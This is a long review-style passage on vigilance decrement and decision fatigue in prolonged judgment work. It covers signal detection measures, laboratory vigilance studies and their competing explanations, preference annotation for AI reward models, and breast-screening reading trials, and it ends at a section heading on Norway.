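# Vigilance decrement and decision fatigue in prolonged human judgment work

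## What can change when one person judges for hours

Vigilance decrement is the decline in how well a person detects rare signals as they spend longer on a task. Decision fatigue is the claim that making many decisions makes people more likely to choose the option that takes least effort or leaves things as they are. Both terms are applied to people who judge item after item for hours, such as radiologists reading scans, parole judges, content moderators and workers who label data for machine learning. They are separate claims with separate evidence, and a person can show one without the other, although both are called "fatigue" in ordinary speech.

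Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, the usual cause is a change in how readily inspectors call an item faulty, and remedies based on this diagnosis would fail if inspectors had instead become worse at telling good items from bad.

### Three kinds of judging work

In detection work, an item either contains the target or does not, whatever the judge decides. Researchers can therefore score a radiologist's reading of a scan against whether the scan shows a tumour. Finding out may take a biopsy or years of follow-up, however, and patients whose scans look healthy seldom get a biopsy.

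Most discretionary decisions, such as whether to grant parole or prescribe an antibiotic, have no known correct answer to check them against. Law and guidelines narrow the choice, but two competent people can decide the same case differently without either making a mistake. Researchers can instead measure how often the answer is yes and whether that rate changes through the day, as a much-debated study of Israeli parole rulings did. A change in the rate does not show that the later decisions were worse, because the early ones may have been too generous or the mix of cases may have changed. Later outcomes help only in part, because a parole board can find out whether a prisoner it released offended again, but not whether a prisoner it kept would have done so.

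These two kinds of work overlap. Stanislaw and Todorov count jury verdicts as detection tasks because a defendant is either guilty or not, though a court can rarely check whether the verdict was right.

In comparison work, the judge sees two or more items and picks the better one. Sometimes there is a right answer, as when one of two solutions to an arithmetic problem contains an error, but often there is only a preference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that labels comparing AI responses are judgments people make under particular instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable people may disagree. Without an answer key, researchers measure how often judges agree with each other, or how often one person gives the same label when shown the same item again, which is called self-agreement. Self-agreement can be low even in studies that aren't about fatigue. For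 *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but it suggests how much ordinary inconsistency researchers would have to distinguish from a decline over one session.

### Four clocks

Four things change as a person judges for hours. The first is time on task, which is how long the person has been doing the same task without a real break. The second is the number of decisions made so far. The third is the time of day, together with the hours since the person woke up. The fourth is total exposure, the weeks or months spent on this kind of material, which matters most when the material is disturbing.

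On an ordinary working day, all four clocks advance together, so a graph of errors by hour is consistent with an explanation based on any of them. Writers who cite such a graph as proof of "decision fatigue" have chosen one of four possible explanations. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes one such overlap, in which alertness changes slowly both with the daily rhythm of sleep and waking and with long stretches of continued performance.

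As a hypothetical example, two content moderators, Ana and Ben, are at work at three in the afternoon. Ana, who is in her first week, got up at eight. She has reviewed long videos since half past twelve without a break and has decided only 25 cases. Ben, who has done the job for two years, got up at four. He has decided 600 short posts today and came back from lunch ten minutes ago. Ana's time on task is much longer than Ben's, but he has been awake much longer, made far more decisions and had far more exposure to the material. If Ben makes more mistakes than Ana, time on task is a poor explanation. If Ana makes more, time on task could explain it, but so could her inexperience.

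Researchers can design studies to separate the effects of time on task, time of day, the number of decisions made and total exposure. A break resets time on task but doesn't change the others, so a recovery right after a break suggests that time on task caused the decline. Klein and Feltmate report that Norman Mackworth, who ran the first major laboratory studies of vigilance in the 1940s, saw this kind of recovery after half an hour's rest. Breaks outside the laboratory are harder to interpret because people also eat and walk around. Staggered starting times separate time of day from time on task, and items of unequal length separate the number of decisions from the time spent. Total exposure is the hardest to isolate because it requires following the same people for weeks.

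A session is a stretch of judging between two substantial breaks, and a shift may include several sessions. Performance can fall within each session and recover between them, in which case an average over the shift will hide most of the change.

### Sensitivity, criterion and lapses

Suppose a radiologist finds fewer tumours in the fourth hour than in the first. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar research in the 1950s, distinguishes two possible explanations and provides a way to test which one applies.

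The theory assumes that each item gives the judge some amount of evidence, such as how suspicious a shadow looks. Targets give more evidence on average than non-targets, but the two ranges overlap: some tumours look harmless and some harmless shadows look like tumours. The judge says yes when the evidence passes a cutoff, the criterion. A yes to a target is a hit, and a yes to a non-target is a false alarm. From the two rates come two measures:

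d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. The first measure, d′ (read "d-prime"), is sensitivity, or how well the judge tells targets from non-targets. At 0 the judge cannot tell them apart. The second, c, measures the criterion. It is 0 when the judge leans neither way, positive when the judge leans towards no and negative when the judge leans towards yes. A higher c means fewer hits and fewer false alarms.

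If the radiologist's hit rate falls from 80% to 70% while the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 6%, d′ barely changes, from 2.12 to 2.08, but c rises from 0.22 to 0.52. The radiologist distinguishes tumours from harmless shadows almost as well as before but needs more evidence before reporting a tumour. Even so, the share of tumours missed rises from 20% to 30%.

The overall error rate would not show this. If 20 scans in every 1,000 contain a tumour, the radiologist judges 898 correctly at the start and about 935 later, because the false alarms avoided far outnumber the two extra tumours missed. Whether that counts as a decline depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, which the formulas cannot determine.

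The hit rate alone also can't show whether sensitivity fell or the criterion became stricter. If the same ten-point fall in hits had come only from lost sensitivity, with c staying at 0.22, false alarms would have risen to about 17%. For this reason, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) object in *Beyond detection rate* to the habit of measuring vigilance only by detections. They add that in many vigilance tasks people make almost no false alarms even at the start, so false alarms can hardly fall further, and a stricter criterion looks just like a loss of sensitivity.

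A third possibility, which the two formulas leave out, is that the judge may not process some items at all. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley treat such a lapse as a trial on which the response does not depend on the stimulus, so the answer is effectively a guess. They list distraction, drifting thoughts, seconds-long "microsleeps" and losing track of the task's goal among the possible causes. When targets are rare, the natural guess is that the item is not a target.

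Lapses of this sort distort both measures. If the radiologist keeps the original sensitivity and criterion but lapses on one scan in eight and passes each of those scans as healthy, hits drop to 70% again and false alarms to 8.75%. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.88 and a c of 0.42, as if the radiologist had become less able and more cautious, though neither is true of the scans the radiologist attended to.

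| What changed | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first hour) | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Stricter criterion | 70% | 6% | 2.08 | 0.52 |
| Lower sensitivity only | 70% | 17% | 1.49 | 0.22 |
| Lapses on one item in eight, all answered "no" | 70% | 8.75% | 1.88 | 0.42 |

A stricter criterion, a loss of sensitivity and lapses can all produce the same number of missed tumours. Nobody can tell for certain which one occurred from hits and false alarms alone because, as Gyles and colleagues note, two observed rates are too few to estimate sensitivity, criterion, lapse rate and guessing rate together. Researchers can separate the three by varying how obvious the targets are. A judge with a stricter criterion misses borderline targets but still catches obvious ones, while a judge who lapses misses both at the same rate. Plotting the share of yes answers against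 signal strength gives an S-shaped curve. A change of criterion moves the curve sideways, a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses pull its top below 100%.

### Preference annotation

People who compare AI responses for training do what is called preference annotation. An annotator reads a prompt (a user's question or instruction) and two or more responses, then records which response is better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), they first scored each response alone, for things like factual grounding and safety, and then compared the responses side by side. Developers collect thousands of these labels to train a reward model, typically a language model with an extra layer that turns a response into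 a single score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If the scores are equal, each response has an even chance of being preferred, and if A scores 2.2 higher, people are expected to choose it about 90% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Developers then tune the AI system towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

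The radiologist's stricter criterion has no direct counterpart when a judge must pick one of two items. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that the judge compares the items with each other, not with a cutoff, so the share of correct choices reflects sensitivity alone, provided that the judge does not favour one position. By their conversion formula, d′ values of 2.12 and 2.08 both correspond to 93% correct choices in a side-by-side task, so the change that raised missed tumours by half would not visibly alter this share. If the scale includes "about the same", the annotator does need a cutoff for how large a difference justifies choosing one item, and a tired annotator might use the middle option more.

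Lapses carry over fully, but they are harder to detect. A random pick between two responses is right half the time, and *Sit still and pay attention*, a study of children's concentration during perceptual tests, gives this as the reason many lapses in its two-choice task probably went unnoticed. Suppose attentive annotators prefer response A 90% of the time, which implies a score gap of 2.2 in the reward model. If they lapse on one comparison in ten and pick at random, A's share falls to 86% and the gap shrinks to about 1.8. The model still ranks A first, but with less confidence. A tired annotator who follows an easy rule, such as choosing the longer response, could do more damage than one who picks at random, because random errors tend to cancel out over many labels, while a reward model can learn the rule.

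## Vigilance decrement: the laboratory finding and its explanations

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. The operators were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they overlooked more submarines the longer they watched their screens, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter on monitoring by tank crews.

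### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built the Clock Test, a laboratory version of the operators' task, and published his results in 1948. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, and the observer had to report it.

Accounts differ on how often the skips occurred. Shalev gives twelve in 20 minutes, while io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about twelve per half-hour. Both would be correct if the twelve skips in each half-hour all fell within 20 minutes. By these figures, a two-hour watch had between 48 and 72 skips among 7,200 movements, so at most one movement in a hundred was a target.

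*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then more gradually for the rest of the two-hour session. Shalev calls the same early fall drastic. How large the fall looks depends partly on whether one counts hits or misses. Klein and Feltmate reproduce three curves from different laboratories, all with about 30 signals an hour. In the highest curve, hits drop from about 85% to about 75%, so misses rise from about 15% to about 25%. In the other two, hits start at around 70% and end just above 50%.

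Mackworth also varied the conditions of the watch. Some observers worked for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them, and after the rest they detected skips as well as they had at the start. Others watched the clock for two hours while waiting for a telephone message. The only message came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for the call worsened their performance overall, but they improved sharply when it came. Another group also watched a display of an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth warned these observers to expect more signals in the zone, but the warning made no difference.

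Klein and Feltmate add that feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, whereas urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. They count the telephone call as another interruption, while Shalev describes its message as motivating. Since the call both interrupted and encouraged the observers, we can't tell which of the two mattered. The explanations below differ on this point.

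Later experiments confirmed that most of the decline comes early. *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts its end at 20 to 35 minutes in many tasks, with at least half of it in the first 15 minutes. Demanding tasks can produce a decline within the first few minutes. However, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), a review of the theories, notes that individuals seldom follow this smooth group curve and that some studies find no decline at all. A study of long shifts that compares the third hour with the fourth could miss a decline that was over within 30 minutes.

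Hancock has argued that the decrement is a product of the laboratory, where experimenters impose monitoring tasks that nobody would choose to do. In response, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring in which performance also declined over time. Those studies show that the effect occurs outside laboratories, but they do not rule out Hancock's suggestion that imposing the task causes the decline, since employers also impose such tasks.

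### Comparing from memory or side by side

Until the early 1960s, researchers mostly measured the decrement only by counting detections. When they began to calculate sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), the results conflicted. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the change over a watch to a stricter criterion, while J. Mackworth (a different Mackworth) and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity using versions of the clock task. Klein and Feltmate point out that Mackworth and Taylor's observers had to respond far more often, about every five seconds compared with once a minute or less. But a fast pace could not be the whole explanation, because Broadbent and Gregory found no loss of sensitivity in 1965 with flashes every 3.5 seconds.

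In 1977, Parasuraman and Davies proposed a taxonomy of vigilance tasks in which sensitivity falls only when items come quickly, at intervals of 2.5 seconds or less, and the observer has to compare each item with a standard held in memory. Researchers call tasks that require this comparison successive. In a simultaneous task, each item contains all the information needed to judge it, as Martin, Whittaker and Johnston explain in *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement* (2022). Deciding whether a line is longer than usual is a successive task, while deciding which of two lines on the screen is longer is a simultaneous one.

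Parasuraman tested the idea in 1979 with sounds. Some observers heard bursts of noise and listened for a tone hidden in a few of them, which is a simultaneous task. Others heard a repeated tone and listened for a slightly louder one, which they could recognise only by remembering the usual loudness. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute, and about one in 15 was a target at both speeds. Over 45 minutes, hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, as they do when the criterion becomes stricter. Sensitivity fell only in the group that listened for the louder tone at the faster speed. In a further experiment with lights, sensitivity again fell only when observers had to remember the standard.

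See and colleagues re-examined the taxonomy in 1995 by combining 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. Where they could, they calculated the effect as the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch, divided by a measure of how much the scores varied. Klein and Feltmate report that the average effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and that the vast majority of conditions showed some loss. See and colleagues concluded that sensitivity falls in many kinds of task, including ones in which Parasuraman and Davies had expected no decline.

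The meta-analysis also added a distinction between sensory tasks, in which the target differs physically (in loudness or brightness, for example), and cognitive tasks, in which the observer judges symbols such as digits or letters. In sensory tasks that required a comparison from memory, the predicted loss grew from almost nothing at the slowest pace to about 1.0 at the fastest, as the taxonomy would suggest. But memory load alone does not explain the full pattern, because the loss also grew with pace, to about 0.5, in cognitive tasks that did not require a comparison from memory. It shrank slightly with pace in sensory tasks without such a comparison and in cognitive tasks with one.

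The rate at which items appear affects detection even when the proportion of targets stays the same. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes this rate as probably the strongest influence on vigilance among the physical features of a task. Observers can rest briefly between items that come at regular intervals, and they do worse when irregular timing removes these pauses.

### How rare false alarms distort d′

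*Beyond detection rate* warns about a floor on false alarms, which may make many of the sensitivity losses that See and colleagues counted look larger than they are.

An example shows how this creates a false drop in d′. Suppose an observer's true d′ stays at 4.00 throughout a watch and only the criterion becomes stricter. Each block of the watch has 200 non-targets.

| | Hits | True false-alarm rate | Most likely count in 200 | True d′ | Calculated d′ |
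|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 80% | 0.08% | 0 | 4.00 | 3.65 |
| Last block | 65% | 0.015% | 0 | 4.00 | 3.19 |

The true false-alarm rate falls to about a fifth of what it was, but the observer will probably make no false alarms in either block. The formula for d′ can't use a rate of zero, because z(0) is minus infinity, so researchers substitute a small number. One common substitute is half a false alarm, or 0.25% here. Since the substitute is the same in both blocks, the fall in hits appears as a loss of sensitivity, and the calculated change in criterion is only half the real one.

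Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that this error could account for many of the sensitivity losses reported in modern vigilance tasks, which are often short and easy. In their experiment, people watched a series of words and responded to the names of four-legged creatures. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For another, a few were lures, which named creatures without four legs. The lures appeared as often as the targets and were easier to mistake for them. Sensitivity appeared to fall in both groups when the researchers included all the non-targets in the calculation. When they compared targets only with lures, sensitivity did not fall, though the criterion still became stricter.

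The argument works well for tasks in which false alarms are rare, but it does not cover all the older evidence. Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 with objections to its theory and methods, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues overlooked large parts of the literature. For example, J. Mackworth and Taylor ran experiments in 1963 in which most conditions produced a substantial number of false alarms. They reported that sensitivity fell even in forced-choice tests, where the observer must choose between alternatives and the criterion is irrelevant.

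The choice of signal detection measure can also change the result. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019) repeated the word experiment over the internet. Its results matched those of Thomson and colleagues when the researchers used corrected measures, but not when they used the traditional ones.

Simulations by McCarley and colleagues, described by Klein and Feltmate, show that another measure of sensitivity, A′, falls whenever the criterion moves away from neutral, even if true sensitivity stays the same. A stricter criterion could therefore have produced the small declines in A′ that several studies reported, including a fall from about 0.905 to 0.886 in one by Feltmate and colleagues. In the same simulations, A_z, a measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination, performed well when false alarms were few. In the example above, it would fall only from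 0.995 to 0.988.

### Studies that vary how obvious the targets are

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by including borderline items, which produce plenty of errors, and comparing psychometric curves from early and late in the watch. These S-shaped curves show how often people answer yes at each signal strength.

McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared the psychometric curves of 99 young adults in the first and last blocks of a visual task. They found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses in the last block, so their evidence indicates that the loss of sensitivity was real.

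It has been much less consistent since then. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, ran a version of the experiment online with 129 people, who judged whether the gap between two marks was wider than a set distance. The researchers compared the first and last four minutes and found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a stricter criterion. The evidence of lower sensitivity was only "anecdotal", a statistical label for evidence that barely favours one hypothesis over another.

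*Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, 2022), a commentary on the 2021 study, applied the same method to existing data from 553 people. They had done a test in which they usually reported which way an arrow pointed but also had to notice when it sat higher or lower than its neighbours. The commentary found a stricter criterion and more lapses, but no robust change in sensitivity. It suggests that McCarley and Yamani's participants, who had to remember the standard distance, may have remembered it less exactly rather than become worse at seeing the gap. The arrow test does not require this kind of memory, because the neighbouring arrows show where the target should be.

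This suggestion would preserve part of Parasuraman and Davies's taxonomy, but a larger experiment counts against it. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, 356 people judged gaps against a set distance, at 40 items a minute and with moving visual noise on the screen. The researchers chose these conditions to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but found decisive evidence against one. Instead, people adopted a stricter criterion, lapsed more often and guessed yes less often during lapses. The researchers also reanalysed data from an earlier study and concluded that its apparent loss of sensitivity came from fitting the wrong statistical model.

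The results of smaller studies are similar. In *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, a preregistered replication (one whose plan is published before data collection), Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) attributed most of the decrement to criterion and lapses. These replications share researchers and methods with the original study, so they are easy to compare with it but less independent than their number suggests.

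Skinner and Giesbrecht's group used a different task, which they had recommended in *Beyond detection rate*. Images follow one another on a screen, and a few stay slightly longer than the rest. Detections can decline within three minutes, so researchers can produce the decrement several times in one visit. The group also proposed using instructions or rewards to make people more willing to say yes at the start, so that there would be enough false alarms to measure.

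In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) then ran a version in which 90% of images lasted 1.64 seconds and 10% lasted 2.04 seconds. People had to answer "short" or "long" for every image, so the researchers could tell a missing answer from a "no". Over blocks of about five minutes, hits and false alarms fell and c rose, while d′ showed no reliable change. Missing answers became more common but did not account for the change in c. Some people may have pressed "short" without paying attention, which would have raised c but also lowered d′. The task required a comparison from memory at about 36 images a minute, so sensitivity could be expected to fall under Parasuraman and Davies's rule. The results come from a conference poster, and its estimate for d′ does not rule out a small loss.

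These tasks all involve simple visual differences, and the evidence on judgments of meaning is more mixed. Gyles and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment in which people looked at pairs of digits. When a target was any pair that differed by no more than one, detections fell over time. When the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14, detections rose. Later researchers could not reproduce the rise. Gyles and colleagues suspect that signal detection theory is unsuited to many such tasks, because anyone paying attention can tell that 7 and 8 differ by one, so an error is more likely a guess or a slip.

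In one experiment, people saw four three-digit numbers for a second and a half and judged whether they came from the higher of two overlapping ranges. The digits were easy to read, but the overlap made the answer uncertain. From the first four minutes to the last four, people lapsed more often, and when they lapsed they were less likely to guess "yes", meaning the higher range. Their estimates of the average also became more precise, perhaps through practice. These changes partly cancelled out, so the effect on their answers was small. The result is useful because the task is closer to weighing evidence than to spotting a faint signal, but it is weak evidence about hours of work.

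Together, these studies give good evidence for a stricter criterion and more lapses, but weak evidence for a general loss of sensitivity. Gyles and colleagues attribute most of the fall in detections to the stricter criterion.

### Expecting fewer targets

The criterion may become stricter because people's expectations change, rather than because they are tired. People often begin a vigilance task expecting more targets than there are. As they learn how rare targets are, they say yes less often, until the number of yes answers roughly matches the number of targets. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation. It also fits an experiment that Baddeley and Colquhoun published in 1969, in which targets made up between 2% and 36% of items. The criterion became stricter over time, more so when targets were rarer, and d′ did not change.

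This change is reasonable for an observer who wants to make as few errors as possible overall, but it is a problem for an employer who cares mainly about missed targets. Rest would be the wrong remedy, and it would be more direct to tell observers accurately at the start how often targets occur, or to add occasional test items that make targets more common. Learning cannot explain the whole decrement, however, because the observers in Mackworth's experiment recovered fully after half an hour's rest, and they had presumably not forgotten how rarely the pointer skipped.

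### Four explanations of failing attention

Researchers have proposed several theories of why attention itself might fail. Each explains some results well and has trouble with others.

**Resource depletion** is the most popular explanation. Its proponents, including Warm and colleagues, hold that watching for rare signals is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the observer can restore it. (The theory resembles ego depletion, which concerns self-control and rests on different experiments.) The best evidence is that more demanding tasks produced a larger decrement in several studies. Sleep loss, which would leave less capacity to begin with, also makes the decrement worse.

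Mackworth's telephone call is difficult for this theory to explain. The short message gave the observers no rest, yet their performance rose sharply. Experiments by Adams and colleagues pose a similar problem. People monitored between 6 and 36 sources of signals for several hours with little or no decrement, though they missed many signals throughout. The recent studies of psychometric curves are also hard to reconcile with the theory because, as Gyles and colleagues note, a shrinking capacity should reduce sensitivity. Proponents could answer that capacity runs out in brief episodes, which would appear as lapses. But nobody can measure the capacity directly, so proponents can fit the theory to many results after the fact. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls the theory "at best a qualitative and vague model".

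According to **underload** theories, by contrast, vigilance tasks demand too little, so observers become bored and respond mechanically, or their attention drifts to their own thoughts (mind wandering). People report more thoughts unrelated to the task as time passes. Ariga and Lleras (2011) found that people performed worse on a less demanding task than on a dual task, and other researchers improved performance by making tasks more varied or engaging. Underload also explains the increase in lapses, since a distracted observer may not process an item at all.

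It accounts less well for the finding that faster and harder tasks often make the decrement worse. In a 1963 experiment by Jerison, observers watched three displays at once, and their detections began to fall from the first signal, before boredom could plausibly have set in. Klein and Feltmate report that jumping spiders' detections fell from about 57% to 40% over three periods of roughly four minutes, and that humans showed a similar decline. Wandering thoughts seem an unlikely cause in spiders, although spiders and humans need not decline for the same reason.

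**Resource control**, proposed by Thomson, Besner and Smilek in 2015, combines parts of both theories. In this account, mental capacity stays constant, but the mind tends to wander unless a person keeps it on the task. This control weakens over time, so more capacity goes to other thoughts. A hard task needs most of the capacity, so even a small diversion harms performance. An easy task leaves room for more diversion, but it may also hold attention less well. The theory can therefore explain why both kinds of task sometimes show a decrement. A 2022 study by Luna and colleagues found that control declined during a task, which gives the theory some direct support.

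The theory has to explain why control weakens if capacity does not. Thomson and colleagues suggest that people adopt less effortful strategies once they notice how rare the targets are. But in work that Klein and Feltmate summarise, performance on fast streams of items declines by a similar amount whether targets are frequent or infrequent. Like depletion, resource control implies a loss of sensitivity, unless attention leaves the task completely for short periods. Recent experiments have mostly failed to find such a loss.

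**Opportunity cost** theories offer a reason for the loss of control. Kurzban and colleagues argued in 2013 that people continually compare the value of the current task with the value of whatever else they could be doing, usually without realizing it. On this view, observers can still detect the signals but become less willing to make the effort as the task becomes less rewarding than the alternatives. The best evidence comes from studies that introduce a reward during the watch. Performance improved in one such study by Reteig and colleagues, which would be surprising if the observers had no capacity left.

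But the improvement was brief. If the decline depended only on value, a reward that remained on offer should have kept performance high. Similarly, the wartime radar operators missed more submarines as the watch went on, even though a missed submarine could sink Allied ships. Kurzban's theory can allow for both cases if only immediate rewards matter, such as an interesting event on the screen, but then it is harder to predict which rewards should work.

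Christie and Schrater have tried to combine depletion with opportunity cost. In their model, active brain cells run short of glucose, and the brain can draw on a reserve stored in neighbouring cells when a task seems worth it. This would explain how a reward could produce a short recovery. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* considers the evidence too thin to show that glucose plays a causal role.

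Proponents do not always spell out what their theories mean for the design of work, but the mechanisms suggest different expectations.

| Explanation | Breaks | Pay | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource depletion | Need to be long and restful enough to restore capacity | Has little effect once capacity is low | Decline is faster |
| Underload | Any interesting interruption helps, even a short one | Helps if it makes the work more engaging | Decline is slower if the difficulty holds attention |
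| Resource control | Help if they restore control over attention | Helps while people can keep their attention on the task | Decline is faster unless the task is also more absorbing |
| Opportunity cost | Help if they make other activities less tempting | Has a lasting effect if the reward continues | Decline is faster unless the reward or interest also rises |

All four theories can explain why rest helps, so the recovery in Mackworth's experiment does not favour any of them. Short or busy breaks would be a better test, since depletion predicts that they help less. The effect of pay distinguishes the theories more clearly. In Reteig's study, pay briefly improved performance, which is more improvement than depletion would suggest but less than opportunity cost would.

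The evidence on harder tasks is mixed, partly because "harder" can mean different things. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that people's performance declines more when targets are difficult to see, but that people perform better when targets vary more in appearance. Faint targets make each judgment more demanding, while varied ones may also make the work less monotonous. Luna and colleagues found a clear decrement when mental load was low or high, but none when it was moderate. A later study by Hemmerich and colleagues did not reproduce that pattern.

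Practice can make a demanding task easier without changing the items. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people trained for several hundred trials, until they could recognise the targets almost automatically. Their performance then stayed stable throughout the session, but declined on tasks that still required deliberate effort.

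## Radiologists and endoscopists across long reading sessions

Breast screening in England finds cancer in about nine of every 1,000 women, so cancers are about as rare among mammograms (breast X-rays) as skips were among the movements of Mackworth's pointer. Mammogram readers are trained experts, and a cancer they miss can be fatal, so their work is a good test of whether the decrement seen in the laboratory extends to skilled judgment.

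In medical papers, "sensitivity" means the share of cancers that a reader catches, which is the hit rate, not d′. "Specificity" means the share of healthy people whom the reader correctly clears, or 100% minus the false-alarm rate.

### Reading the same batch in opposite directions

In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. Readers work in batches of mammograms taken on one machine in one day, and both normally read a batch in the same order. If attention fades through a batch, both readers are least attentive when examining the same women's mammograms.

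Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy in which the two readers went through the batch in opposite directions. The trial ran for a year at 46 screening centres, with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. For each of about 37,700 batches, software chose at random whether both readers went forwards, both went backwards, or one went each way. Because some pairs both went backwards, a reader working in reverse could not tell which group the batch belonged to.

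Randomly reversing the reading order separates the effect of a reader's progress through a batch from differences between the women in it. Women X-rayed late in the day might differ from those X-rayed early, and in ordinary records that difference would look like an effect of time on task. In a reversed batch, the women who would have come last come first. The reader's start time, sleep and earlier work that day do not depend on the reading order, so on average they are the same in both groups. The design cannot separate the effect of minutes worked from that of decisions made, because both increase with each case.

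When two readers went through the cases in opposite directions, disagreements, recalls and detected cancers did not increase. All three should have increased if readers became less vigilant, because a fresh reader would flag cancers that a tired one passed.

| | Same direction | Opposite directions | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer detected | 0.87% | 0.88% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
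| Woman recalled | 4.17% | 4.14% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

The researchers designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The upper end of the confidence interval is below that, so the trial gives good evidence against a benefit that large.

Several features of the trial could have hidden a smaller effect. About 13% of the women in the opposite-direction group did not have their mammograms read as planned. At most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, although the result was the same at the 16 centres that prevented this. The batches were also short, with a median of 35 women, and reading 40 cases takes only 20 to 30 minutes. In laboratory studies, however, much of the decline has usually happened within that time. Reversing the reading order also made no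 difference in batches that were at least the second of the day for both readers.

Individual readers recalled fewer women as they went through a batch, from 6.4% at the first position to 4.6% at the fortieth, while their odds of detecting a cancer stayed almost the same. Differences among the women accounted for part of the fall in recalls. Adjusting for age and for whether a woman had attended before reduced the estimated fall in the odds of recall over 40 cases from 17% to 11%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the disagreement rate did not change because readers find different features suspicious, so the extra recalls early in a batch may not fall on the same women.

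### Two hundred cases without a break

In 2016 the researchers could count only the cancers that readers found, because missed cancers are discovered later. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) had three more years of records for their follow-up paper, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, which analysed 1,069,566 women from the trial. Screening had found cancer in 8,761 of them, and another 2,046 were diagnosed from symptoms within three years. Not all of these 2,046 cancers had been missed at screening, since some tumours grow between screenings.

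The researchers used the time stamp on each decision to join batches that a reader had examined in succession. They counted 20 minutes without a decision as a break and followed the first reader of each case up to the 200th case after a break. For most readers, this meant more than two hours of work.

The recall rate fell from 4.66% of women at the start to 3.99% at the 40th case, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th. The average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. Neither the share of cancers detected nor d′ changed significantly, but c rose. In a national programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the first and last recall rates would amount to 28,400 unnecessary recalls.

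The researchers checked whether something other than time on task could explain the fall in recalls. The fall appeared whether readers went through a batch forwards or backwards, so differences between the women did not cause it. It also appeared when the researchers compared only sessions above a given length, which rules out the explanation that quick readers with low recall rates supplied most of the late cases. But readers could stop when they felt tired, so the results may not hold for someone who has to finish 200 cases.

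Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that readers became more accurate with time on task. Overall accuracy did improve, but it depends almost entirely on false alarms because cancers are so rare. The evidence that readers missed no more cancers is weaker. For every five further cases, the estimated odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, this compounds to about 8% lower odds of detection, with a range from 21% lower to 3% higher. These figures are consistent with either no loss in detection or a loss that matters to patients.

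A stricter criterion alone would cause a loss within this range. Specificity was 95.3% over the first 30 cases of a working day and 96.5% for cases 91 to 200. If a reader catches 80% of cancers at first and d′ stays the same, the change in criterion that produces this rise in specificity would lower the hit rate to about 76%. The reader would then miss about one in 20 of the cancers they would have caught at the start.

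### Norway's three million readings

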